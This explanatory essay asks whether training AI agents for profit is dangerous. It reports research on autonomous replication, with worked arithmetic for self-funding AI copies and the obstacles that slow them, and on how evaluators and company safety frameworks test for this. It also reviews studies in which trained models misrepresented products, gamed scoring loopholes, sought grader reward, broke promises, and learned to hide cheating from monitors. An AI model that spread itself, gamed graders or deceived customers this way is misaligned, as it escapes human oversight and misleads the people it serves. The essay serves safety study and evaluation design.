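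The answers also change a lot with the wording of the prompt. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short passage to the end of each prompt. When the passage encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act, a version of the Chinese model Qwen3 showed instrumental convergence in 82% of its answers. When the passage demanded openness and forbade things like resisting shutdown, the rate fell to 3%. This is mostly encouraging for anyone writing the instructions for a profit test, because a few extra lines may make a large difference. But it also makes it hard to measure a fixed tendency, and someone who wants the behaviour can produce it just as easily.

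Training also changes the answers, with the rate rising and then falling where the theory might suggest a steady rise. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 versions of OLMo-3, a small open model, saved at successive stages of training. The rate was 25% before reinforcement learning and related training, rose to 46% early in reinforcement learning, and ended at 12%. Two grading models agreed on only 69% of labels on average, and on 55% at the peak, so the fall is more reliable than the exact percentages.

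The reinforcement learning in that study rewarded answers that a program could check, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Alparslan and colleagues note that such tasks give a model little direct reason to acquire resources. Their result is weak reassurance about profit tests, because training a model on profit gives it a very direct reason to acquire them.

### Autonomous replication and adaptation

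A more practical worry doesn't depend on what most AI systems would want. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. They worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An AI is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of these things by itself:

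1. make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
2. use money or other resources to get more computing power
3. install its own parameters and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself
4. recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another

The agents METR tested in 2023 were far from being able to do this. The definition describes a capability, so an AI can meet it without wanting to spread. It also doesn't require the AI to break out of its developer's computers. METR wanted a threshold that would still be useful if somebody stole or leaked the model's parameters, since the AI then wouldn't need to break out.

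An evaluator can normally estimate roughly the worst a model might do, because the developer controls how many copies run, for how long, and with what tools. Those limits disappear once copies can pay for more copies outside human control. Kinniment and colleagues write that one would then have to consider what the system could do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies could spend their earnings on faster computation or on training better successors. Their numbers could also make up for a lack of skill, since a million copies of a model that is only mediocre at blackmail would be a serious problem.

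The modern Turing test covers the first item on METR's list thoroughly and the fourth fairly well, since most business plans change within several months. It doesn't test whether the agent can rent computers or install itself on them. A pass would therefore be evidence of about half of ARA, though probably the half harder to test in a laboratory.

### An illustration of copies that pay for themselves

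The arithmetic of self-funding is simple. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each copy of an AI earns $30 a day, costs $20 a day to run, and costs $100 to set up. Each copy then has $10 a day left over. If 100 copies pool their surplus, they have $1,000 at the end of the first day, which pays for 10 new copies. The next day 110 copies pay for 11 more. In general,

daily growth = (earnings − running cost) / set-up cost = ($30 − $20) / $100 = 10%

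At 10% growth a day, the population doubles in about 7.3 days. The original 100 copies become about 1,700 after a month and more than 500,000 after three months.

Now suppose that earnings fall to $15 a day and the copies have no savings. Together, 100 copies earn $1,500, which is enough to run only 75 of them the next day. Those 75 can pay for 56, and fewer than ten are left by the ninth day. The copies are hardly less capable than before, but they have crossed from a small profit to a small loss. Profitability is therefore a threshold for self-funded spread. (An AI with a human backer, or one that runs on stolen computers, can spread at a loss.)

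In practice, growth would slow as the copies competed for the same work. If customers will pay only $60,000 a day for that work, 2,000 copies can earn $30 each, but 3,000 can earn only $20 each, and growth stops there. The damage the copies could do depends heavily on the size of the market they find.

The threshold is also far below Suleyman's target. A copy in this example makes $3,650 a year after its running costs, while the modern Turing test requires a gain of $900,000 in a few months. An agent that turned $100,000 into $105,000 after paying for its own computing would fail the test badly but still be above the threshold. The most informative result for judging this danger is therefore whether the agent makes any profit after being charged for its computing. Most agents in real-money trials so far have lost money even without that charge.

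### What earning does not supply

An agent can be good at business and still be unable to replicate. It usually needs an account to receive payments, and banks want to know which person or company they are dealing with. METR's 2023 agents often failed to open accounts even with email providers. An AI could get around some of these obstacles with cryptocurrency, a stolen identity or a human partner, but each has its own risks and drawbacks.

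Having money doesn't guarantee access to computing power either. Large models need expensive chips, and a company that rents them out can refuse a customer or close an account. The AI also needs a copy of its own parameters. Anyone can download the parameters of an open model, but leading developers keep theirs private, so an agent running on a developer's servers would have to steal them first. Finally, a business is visible, so police can seize its servers and marketplaces can ban it, and a thousand near-identical shops are easier to notice than one.

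In the modern Turing test, people remove several of these obstacles. A human opens the bank account and signs the documents, and the authorities have no reason to object to what looks like an ordinary company. Passing the test wouldn't show that the agent could have arranged any of this itself. But if the agent's goals turned out to be wrong halfway through a real-money test, it would already have a working bank account and a respectable name.

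The obstacles are useful even if the AI can get past them, because they raise its costs. In the illustration above, suppose each copy has to spend another $8 a day on hiding from the authorities and paying people to get past identity checks. Growth falls from 10% a day to 2%, and doubling takes five weeks instead of one, which gives people more time to notice and respond. If the extra cost is more than $10 a day, the population can't cover its costs.

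## Earning and replication in dangerous-capability evaluations and safety frameworks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI could do something harmful, and a high score calls for more caution. METR's definition of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), which starts with making money, came out of an early such evaluation. Evaluators have since improved how they measure this ability, while the leading AI companies have mostly taken it off the lists of abilities that require them to act.

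### METR's 2023 pilot

Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents on twelve tasks each, for 48 runs in all. Three of the agents ran on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. The easiest task was finding a password in a computer's files. Others included making a phone call, setting up a Bitcoin wallet and installing an open language model on a rented server. The hardest included fine-tuning a language model (training it further) to handle longer texts, and tricking a student, who had agreed to take part, into giving up a university login.

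None of the tasks required an agent to earn anything. But METR's standing instructions for the simplest agent gave its ultimate goal as "to gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible". METR set this goal to find out whether there was anything to worry about. It is close to the order Suleyman would give, with "resources" in place of "dollars".

The agents mostly worked without help, but a human overseer watched each run. Before an agent did anything that would affect the outside world, the overseer checked that it was safe, and in rare cases simulated the result instead. In the task with the student, for example, overseers would redirect any email to themselves and decide on the reply. METR was measuring capability rather than propensity, so overseers did not let a refusal end a run.

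Agents completed 9 of the 48 runs. All four found the password, two made the phone call, two looked up an election result on Wikipedia, and one correctly listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks. The agents got stuck repeating a failed step, invented results, or blamed the wrong cause when something broke. In one task, the Claude agent had to ensure that its own software would always restart after a crash. It tested its work with a command that would have shut the agent down if METR had not replaced the real software with a stand-in.

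Such a small pilot could support a fairly confident conclusion because METR had picked tasks that it considered easier than ARA. An agent that can't set up a Bitcoin wallet is not going to fund and run copies of itself. But an agent could pass all twelve tasks and still fail to replicate.

Kinniment and colleagues cautioned that their reassuring result might not last. Somebody else could build a more capable agent from the same model, with better tools or more training. They saw a small example of this when the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version, even though OpenAI had trained it to be more helpful and less harmful, which had nothing to do with replication. They also would not extend their result to the next generation of models, which might use 100 times as much effective computing power, unless evaluators also tested those models partway through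 training.

The GPT-4 comparison is also relevant to profit-seeking tests, because if general helpfulness training can improve the skills needed for replication, business training probably can too. The evidence is weak, though, since it consists of a few extra tasks and comes from models that are now very old.

### Splitting the ability into parts

When an agent fails at nearly everything, an evaluator learns little about which missing skill matters most. Later evaluators therefore divided the ability up. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a set of 86 tasks called RepliBench and sorted them into four areas:

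- obtaining resources
- getting a copy of the model's parameters out of the developer's systems
- installing that copy on other computers
- keeping it running there for a long time

AISI ran the tasks in a sealed-off environment, simulating payment processors and cloud providers where possible. It said that a model that can't do some part of replication probably can't replicate, but one that can do every part might still fail to put them together.

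Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rates on AISI's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, although AISI still thought models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. AISI wrote that the improvement had appeared "only in controlled, simplified environments", and it had no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted. The report behind these figures dates from December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Its newest RepliBench results are from the third quarter of that year, so they probably understate what models can do in late 2026.

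A model can score 60% and still be "unlikely to succeed" at replication, because it has to complete every step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replication takes four steps in a row and a model has a 60% chance at each. It completes all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), and has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If its chance at one of the steps is only 1%, it completes all four 0.2% of the time and has about a 2% chance of succeeding in ten attempts, even though its average score over the four steps is still 45%. The chance of success therefore depends heavily on the weakest step, and AISI judged that the weak steps included getting and keeping access to new computers.

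The parts also differ in how well a simulation can test them. A simulated cloud provider can behave much like a real one. A simulated payment processor can test whether an agent knows how to take a payment, but not whether anyone would want to pay. A real-money test gives much better evidence of that.

The modern Turing test has the opposite weakness to RepliBench. Passing it by skill rather than luck is good evidence that an agent can obtain resources, but an agent that fails might still make the far smaller profit needed to fund its own replication. To rule out danger, an evaluator needs easy tasks that a dangerous model would be sure to pass, and Suleyman's task is extremely hard.

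### What company frameworks have required

Many developers publish a safety framework, which names the abilities they consider dangerous and sets out what they will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish one, four joined later, and twelve had published one by December 2025. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must take stronger precautions.

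Anthropic's first framework came closest to treating earning as a warning sign. Anthropic (2023) planned to test whether a model could accumulate resources, "e.g. through fraud", and survive while avoiding shutdown. Each task would take a human expert two to eight hours. If a model passed half of the tasks, Anthropic had to tighten security before training it further and meet stricter conditions before releasing it. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't meet its own requirements. It guessed that a later, more serious level would involve models that could replicate and gather resources indefinitely in the real world.

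After about a year, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up its own preparations, but stricter safeguards would no longer follow automatically. The policy mentioned replication only in brackets, as an example of an ability that might deserve similar attention. The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that, apart from this mention, the policy did not address models copying themselves to outside computers or scheming against their developers.

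Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since decided that the abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not call for the stricter safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 has no threshold for earning or replication. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI that people rely on heavily and that has access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects the last of these to apply first to AI working inside AI companies, where it could tamper with the training of its successors.

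OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split up the company's earlier Model Autonomy category. AI self-improvement became a "tracked" category, which means that OpenAI measures it before releasing a model and specifies the safeguards required at each level. Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), including the ability to "acquire resources to maintain and scale its own operations", became a "research" category, which has no thresholds. OpenAI explained that its account of how ARA would lead to harm was not mature enough. A tracked category must involve a plausible and measurable route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An agent with a million dollars is far below that scale. OpenAI's listed response for ARA is to convert it to a tracked category, so a worrying result would first lead to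 a change in the framework.

Zvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argued that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is "doomed", above all for autonomous replication. This complaint is fair, because what a large population of self-funding copies would do depends on what they found profitable, and nobody can list that beforehand. But OpenAI also has a point, because it is hard to choose a sensible threshold for a danger that nobody can describe.

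Google DeepMind's framework has followed a similar path. Its first version, from May 2024, listed autonomy as a domain alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. By February 2025 the emphasis had shifted to misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, has no level for earning or replication. The nearest is "Stealth and Situational Awareness", which a model reaches when it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control" without further precautions. The ability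 to earn money is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching that level.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds legal pressure, since companies use it to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly responds to the code. It lists loss of control as one of four risk categories, alongside cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI divides loss of control into three tiers. A model in the top tier outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and may escape human control without its monitors noticing. For example, such a model "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures".

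Resource acquisition still appears in a framework, but at a very high level. An agent that made a million dollars selling mugs would have faced competitors, but nobody would have tried to cut off its money. OpenAI also calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

This history shows that passing the modern Turing test would not automatically set off an alarm at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google under these frameworks, though the test's critics might like to claim it would. A decent reason for this is that an AI working in its developer's own data centre doesn't need to earn money, because the developer already pays for the computers. If the most pressing danger is sabotage from inside, business skill is a secondary concern.

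Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI found that replication was harmless. Anthropic's judgement was about fairly low levels of the ability, while OpenAI judged that it didn't yet understand the danger well enough. Independent evaluators continued to follow the subject, and at the end of 2025 AISI was tracking simplified self-replication alongside simplified AI research. Evaluators treat the ability to gain resources as a warning sign, but companies have become reluctant to promise any particular response to it.

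### An achievement in one test and an alarm in the other

The table compares Suleyman's test with a dangerous-capability evaluation for ARA, taking METR's pilot, RepliBench and Anthropic's 2023 policy as models.

| | Modern Turing test | Dangerous-capability evaluation for ARA |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Turn $100,000 into $1 million by legal means | Complete many short tasks that replication would require |
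| Oversight | As little as possible, with a person giving some approvals | Overseers review actions with outside effects, or the agent works in a sealed-off environment |
| What a pass means | The AI can carry out complex projects in the real world | The evaluator can no longer rule out that the AI could replicate |
| What follows from a pass | Nothing fixed in advance, but probably publicity and imitators | More testing, and stronger safeguards if the developer's framework requires them |
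| Who wants a high score | The developer, its investors and its customers | Nobody who hopes to release the model soon |

The vending-machine simulation and RepliBench both require an agent to obtain resources, deal with obstacles and carry on without help. Yet xAI presented its model's simulated profits at a product launch, while AISI would count equal skill at obtaining resources in RepliBench as a step towards replication.

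The same ability can be both an achievement and a reason for concern. A student who knows a lot of chemistry can win a prize for it, and the police might also want to know about that student if explosives went missing. The important differences are in how people react when an AI passes a test and how hard they try to make it pass.

Anthropic's 2023 rule and the modern Turing test treat luck differently. The modern Turing test is meant to show whether an agent is skilled, so it is a flaw that a lucky gambler can pass. Anthropic's rule counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, so a model with a 10% chance of success on each try would pass about 65% of the time. Anthropic made the rule lenient on purpose because it preferred a false alarm to a missed danger, and because it reasoned that somebody could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeds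 much more often.

In the modern Turing test, every human approval makes the achievement less impressive, so a developer who wants a convincing pass has a reason to remove approvals. METR's overseers, by contrast, could step in before a risky action without spoiling the result, because they wanted to know whether the agent could produce the action at all.

### Could a profit score serve as the alarm?

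A defender of profit-seeking tests can reply that the two columns are complementary, because somebody should watch for AI that can fund itself and a rising profit score is one way to notice it. On this view, the developer can welcome a higher score while the safety team treats it as a warning.

The frameworks give the reply some support. Google doesn't expect anyone else to put more effort into using its models for AI research than it does, so it may judge how close it is to its AI research thresholds partly from its own progress. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include AI doing the work. In both cases, a commercial success that the company badly wants also triggers the precautions.

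Commercial ambition helps with measurement. Evaluators looking for danger need to see a model at its best, and a developer that hopes for a low score has little reason to try hard. Anthropic's (2026) list of past changes to its policy includes an admission from 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting good performance out of a model. A company chasing a profit record would be unlikely to make that mistake. Money is also easier to check than most things evaluators measure, because a bank balance is a number. By contrast, Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out its threshold for AI research was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

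An agent's earnings can serve as a warning only if someone has decided what level should trigger it. A threshold of a million dollars is far too high for detecting copies that can pay for themselves, so the tester should set it near the point where the agent first makes a reliable profit after computing costs.

The warning also has to come early enough for the developer to respond. Google uses "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. To apply this to profit, again with invented numbers, suppose the best models' profit in some test doubles every four months and a developer runs the test every six months. Profit can then grow by a factor of about 2.8 between tests (2 to the power of 6/4), so a developer who wants a warning before any model reaches $30,000 has to set the alert at about $10,600. Real progress is less regular. Anthropic's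 early policy included a sixfold safety margin, measured in computing power, but the company dropped the requirement in 2024 because nobody could say with confidence how large the margin should be.

Testers also need to set the number of runs in advance. If a model has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold in any one run, a single run will probably not reveal the danger. A tester who can add or discard runs after seeing the results can get almost any answer. When the test is used as an alarm, a few successes among many attempts should count as a warning, even if the average run loses money.

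The modern Turing test doesn't require any response to a pass. Suleyman's call for a pause applied before a live run, and he attached no consequence to passing. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, defines in advance a "critical" level for cybersecurity, at which the company has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had such capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests over the previous few days, and treated its uncertainty as a reason to disclose.

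Two weeks earlier the same framework had looked less impressive. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that OpenAI models had hacked another company on their own, and that safety experts thought the models might already have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's policy called for action. Even with a written threshold, people can disagree about whether a model has reached it. If the threshold were a profit figure, they would argue less about the number and more about what it meant, because a developer could always attribute a high score to a lucky product or an unusually easy market.

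Competition also puts pressure on the response. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company argued that some of its promises made sense only if other companies matched them, since a careful developer that paused alone might fall behind. Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it clearly leads its competitors in highly capable AI and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy.

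Anthropic's argument may well be right, but it is a problem for anyone relying on a profit alarm. The developer whose model triggers the alarm would have to hold the model back while its rivals advertised similar scores. A promise that the developer can rewrite is unlikely to be enough. Someone without a stake in the launch, such as an outside evaluator or a regulator, should decide whether the alarm has been triggered and when the developer may proceed.

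In a workable version, the developer and an outside evaluator might agree before the test on a simulated market, 20 runs and a charge for computing. If the agent makes a profit in three or more runs, the developer keeps it away from real money and gives the evaluator access to test the other parts of replication. The restriction ends when the evaluator is satisfied that the agent can't do those parts, or that the safeguards would hold if it could. The exact numbers matter less than agreeing on them before anyone has seen the score. Microsoft, Suleyman's employer, is one of the twelve companies on METR's list, so it already has a safety policy to which it could add such a rule.

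The people who run the test would still have to decide whether to publish the scores. A public leaderboard encourages developers to get the best out of their models, which makes the test more sensitive, but it also encourages them to train for the skill the test is supposed to detect. Keeping the scores private removes much of that incentive, but it also removes some of the effort that makes a profit score informative.

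## What happens when models are trained to win customers or rewards

Premise 4 is that choosing agents by profit favours misconduct when it is profitable and testers rarely catch it. This should be easiest to confirm in training, because training can make a rare behaviour common. Anthropic's decision to drop business training that had contributed to dishonesty fits the premise, but this is one company's account of one mix of training tasks. Several experiments measure the effect directly.

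### An early test in text games

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark built from 134 text adventure games. The player reads a scene, picks an action from a list, and earns points for reaching the game's goals. Language models labelled more than half a million scenes for behaviour such as deception, harm to others and gains in power, so each playthrough produced a record of the player's conduct as well as a score.

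*Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026), a dissertation that returns to the benchmark, reports that an agent trained only to earn points behaved less morally and sought more power than one that picked its actions at random. A random agent does plenty of bad things by accident, so doing worse than that means that training for points made the agent more harmful. This was partly because of the goals themselves. In one game, the agent earns points for killing a character called Renfrew. A language-model agent instructed to behave ethically worked out which action would earn those points and chose not to take it.

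Simple measures like that instruction improved conduct. Pan and colleagues concluded that agents could become both more capable and more ethical, so the tradeoff they found between points and ethical conduct was not fixed. The result is also old, and it comes from games whose writers decided which crimes would earn points, while customers may reward different things.

### Competing for simulated customers

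In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a setup closer to a market. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience in three tasks: selling a product, campaigning for a candidate, and posting about a news story.

In the sales task, a model received the description of an electronics product from Amazon and wrote two pitches for it, reasoning privately before each. Twenty simulated customers then chose between the pitches. Each customer was another model, GPT-4o-mini, playing a person with a short biography. El and Zou tried two ways of learning from the choice:

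- **Rejection fine-tuning.** The model learns to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. The losing pitch goes in the bin.
- **Text feedback.** The model does the same, but also learns to predict what each customer thought of the two pitches.

After training on 1,024 products, each model wrote pitches for 1,024 new ones, competing against its untrained version. A larger model, GPT-4o, compared every pitch with the original product description and flagged misrepresentation. In a check of 20 pitches, its labels matched human labels on 18.

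One of the products was a case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model's pitch didn't mention what the case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, the model promised "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, it promised soft, flexible silicone, which wasn't in the product description. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't catch this.

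The table gives the text-feedback results. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference to the audience.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | What the judge flagged | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
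| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

### What the percentages are relative to

The headline figures for sales are a 6.3% gain and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The gain is in percentage points above an even split, so Llama won about 56% of its contests instead of 50%. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or roughly three more misleading pitches in every thousand.

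The two figures also come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning produced the 6.3-point gain and raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. Text feedback produced a smaller gain of 5.9 points and the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation. The election headline reports a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but the vote gain is Llama's and the other two figures are Qwen's. The social-media figures do belong together. Qwen's engagement rose by 7.5%, its disinformation by 188.6%, and its encouragement of unsafe behaviour by 16.3%.

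The 14.0% figure is weak evidence even of a small effect. El and Zou had the judge check the pitches three times, and in two of those passes it flagged 2.54% of them both before and after training. Almost all of the difference comes from the other pass.

An appendix has better evidence for the sales claim. In it, El and Zou repeated everything with customers described by age, sex, education, location and income instead of a biography. With text feedback, Llama's misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every check of the trained model's pitches found a higher rate than any check of the original model's. But Qwen won even more customers in this version (57.8%), while its misrepresentation barely changed, from 1.17% to 1.24%.

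Some other results didn't show the effect either. Llama's disinformation on social media fell under both training methods when the audience had biographies. With the second audience, election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation rose on average with both audiences, so those results are probably more reliable.

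### Did the lies win the customers?

Premise 4 is about misconduct that is rewarded. El and Zou show something slightly different, that some misconduct rose after models were trained for approval. Two of their results also don't fit the simple explanation that lies attract customers and training teaches models to repeat them.

The first is Qwen's sales to the biographical audience. Its misrepresentation rose by between 40% and 57%, depending on the method, but it won almost no extra customers.

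When customers pick the better of two pitches, the winner can be misleading only if at least one of the two was. If a share *q* of all pitches are misleading, the probability of that is 1 − (1 − *q*)², which is just under 2*q* when *q* is small. So even if misleading pitches always beat honest ones, their share among the winners could at most double. Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media started at 1.66%, which puts the ceiling at about 3.3%. It rose to 3.97% after rejection fine-tuning and 4.79% after text feedback, so imitating the winners can't account for the whole increase.

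A plausible explanation is that audiences like vivid, specific writing, and a small model that learns to write this way will sometimes make up details. One of Qwen's posts about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the article said at least 78. A news account shouldn't do this, but it looks more like carelessness than a strategy. Whether a false claim is careless or strategic makes no difference to the person who buys the non-silicone watch case, but it matters for predicting what a more capable model would do. A more capable model may make fewer careless errors, but if it has learned that lying works, it may get better at lying.

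Llama's sales results are at least compatible with the idea that lying helps win customers. If imitation of winning pitches alone explained the rise in misleading pitches from 2.28% to 2.60%, misleading pitches would have to beat honest ones about 57% of the time, which is plausible.

### Simulated customers and real ones

The customers are language models, and what persuades GPT-4o-mini may not persuade a person. To check, El and Zou showed people pairs of Llama's product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated result.

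This answers the objection as far as persuasion goes, but the customers were simulated, so nobody spent money, received the wrong product, or left an angry review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which might reduce the misconduct. They also point out that shoppers may increasingly use AI agents to buy things, in which case a simulated customer is a fair model of the real one.

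A real shop would face some of these costs, so El and Zou's set-up probably exaggerates how much a seller gains by making things up, though less so for a test that ends after a few months.

### Loopholes in the scoring

A model can also raise its score without persuading anybody, if the scoring has a flaw. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests this by using reinforcement learning to train models on four small "vulnerability games", each with a loophole that the instructions don't mention. In one game, the models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests. In the others, they overstated their confidence, copied text to do better on an automatic measure, and altered a score field that the software had left exposed.

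Models often found these tricks, and their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved. A developer who tracked only performance would have missed the problem, as would a tester who tracks only profit.

The tricks carried over to other situations in "structured but limited ways", so a model that learned to cheat in one game did not go on to cheat everywhere. They also spread to other models that learned from the outputs of a model that cheated. In several cases, cheating was harder to remove when a model had learned it through reinforcement learning than when it had copied it from a teacher model. This is a problem for any plan to train a model on profit first and correct its behavior afterwards.

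### Learning what the grader wants

More worryingly, a model might learn a broader habit than a single trick, which is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Such a model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour, so a developer learns very little by watching it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, call this habit "reward-seeking" and found a way to detect it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

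The researchers change what a model believes about its grader and check whether its behaviour changes to match. They train two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. One copy learns that the grader wants single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones, and the other learns the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader wants, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of its developer's.

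They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points in a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. This trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. When the invented documents described a conflict between users and leadership, or between either of them and a fictional European law, the preference changed much less, so training had not simply made the model more obedient to everybody.

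Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can't finish its task without it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, which tempts the model to falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

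The 87% was close to the rate before any documents, so the late version was already breaking its promise most of the time. The documents showed that it would mostly stop if it thought honesty was what counted. A tester may therefore be able to improve a model's conduct by convincing it that conduct affects the score, but the results would be a poor guide to how the model will behave when nobody is scoring.

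The measure also rises when models are trained to cheat. Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tests. On one question of coding style, that version shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. After similar training, Kimi K2.5's shift grew from 2 points to 15. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a companion post, adds that these results matched Redwood's own impression of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

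*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate the main result when it applied the method to the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or OpenAI's run may have been unusual. So far, the growth of reward-seeking has been shown in only one lineage of models.

### Why varied training might spread the habit

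*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer has 100 units of training, and a tenth of what a model learns about a general habit in one task carries over to each other task. If there is only one task, the habit and a trick that works only in that task each get 100 units of practice. If the developer spreads the training evenly over 100 tasks, the trick gets 1 unit. In each task, the habit gets 1 unit directly and 0.1 from each of the other 99 tasks, for a total of 10.9. Both get less practice than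 before, but the habit now gets about 11 times as much as the trick.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a more elaborate toy model, gives two conditions this argument needs. Thinking about the reward must give the model some advantage on average, and it must carry over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Neither condition is guaranteed. One commenter objected that learning to think about the grader takes training, and that a model which still needs the ordinary skill for each task might do better to improve that skill.

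On this account, training a model on a single profit game would mostly teach it tricks for that game. The bigger risk comes from adding the game to a large mixture of other tasks that also reward the model for guessing what the grader will score highly.

### Misconduct or skill?

The same reasoning applies to abilities that nobody objects to. Planning ahead is useful in nearly every task, so varied training should strengthen it too. Another commenter on *Physics of RL* gave the example of arithmetic, which generalises very well and isn't reward-seeking. If a model earns more after training, we can't tell from its profit alone whether it has become more dishonest or just more competent.

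The experiments so far provide much more evidence of misconduct than of dangerous skill. Models learned to exaggerate and exploit loopholes, and o3 became ready to break promises, under scoring that didn't penalise such conduct. This supports premise 4, though the numbers are modest where customers are involved and much larger in tests built around a temptation. The clearest sign of a skill that transfers is that Llama's sales pitches worked on real people, though this was persuasion in the same task it had practised. None of these experiments trained a model to earn money and then checked whether it had also become better at renting servers or running copies of itself, so they don't provide the evidence that the objection about dangerous skill would need.

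### Changing what the score rewards

A tester could deduct points for invented features that customers can't detect, but this may teach the model to hide its cheating. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a model punished for the cheating a monitor detects can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In the earlier example, an invented review earns $50 and costs $500 if the tester detects it. A crude lie that the tester detects half the time loses $200 on average, while a subtle one detected 4% of the time makes $30. Training would make crude lies rarer and subtle ones more common, and the tester would detect fewer lies.

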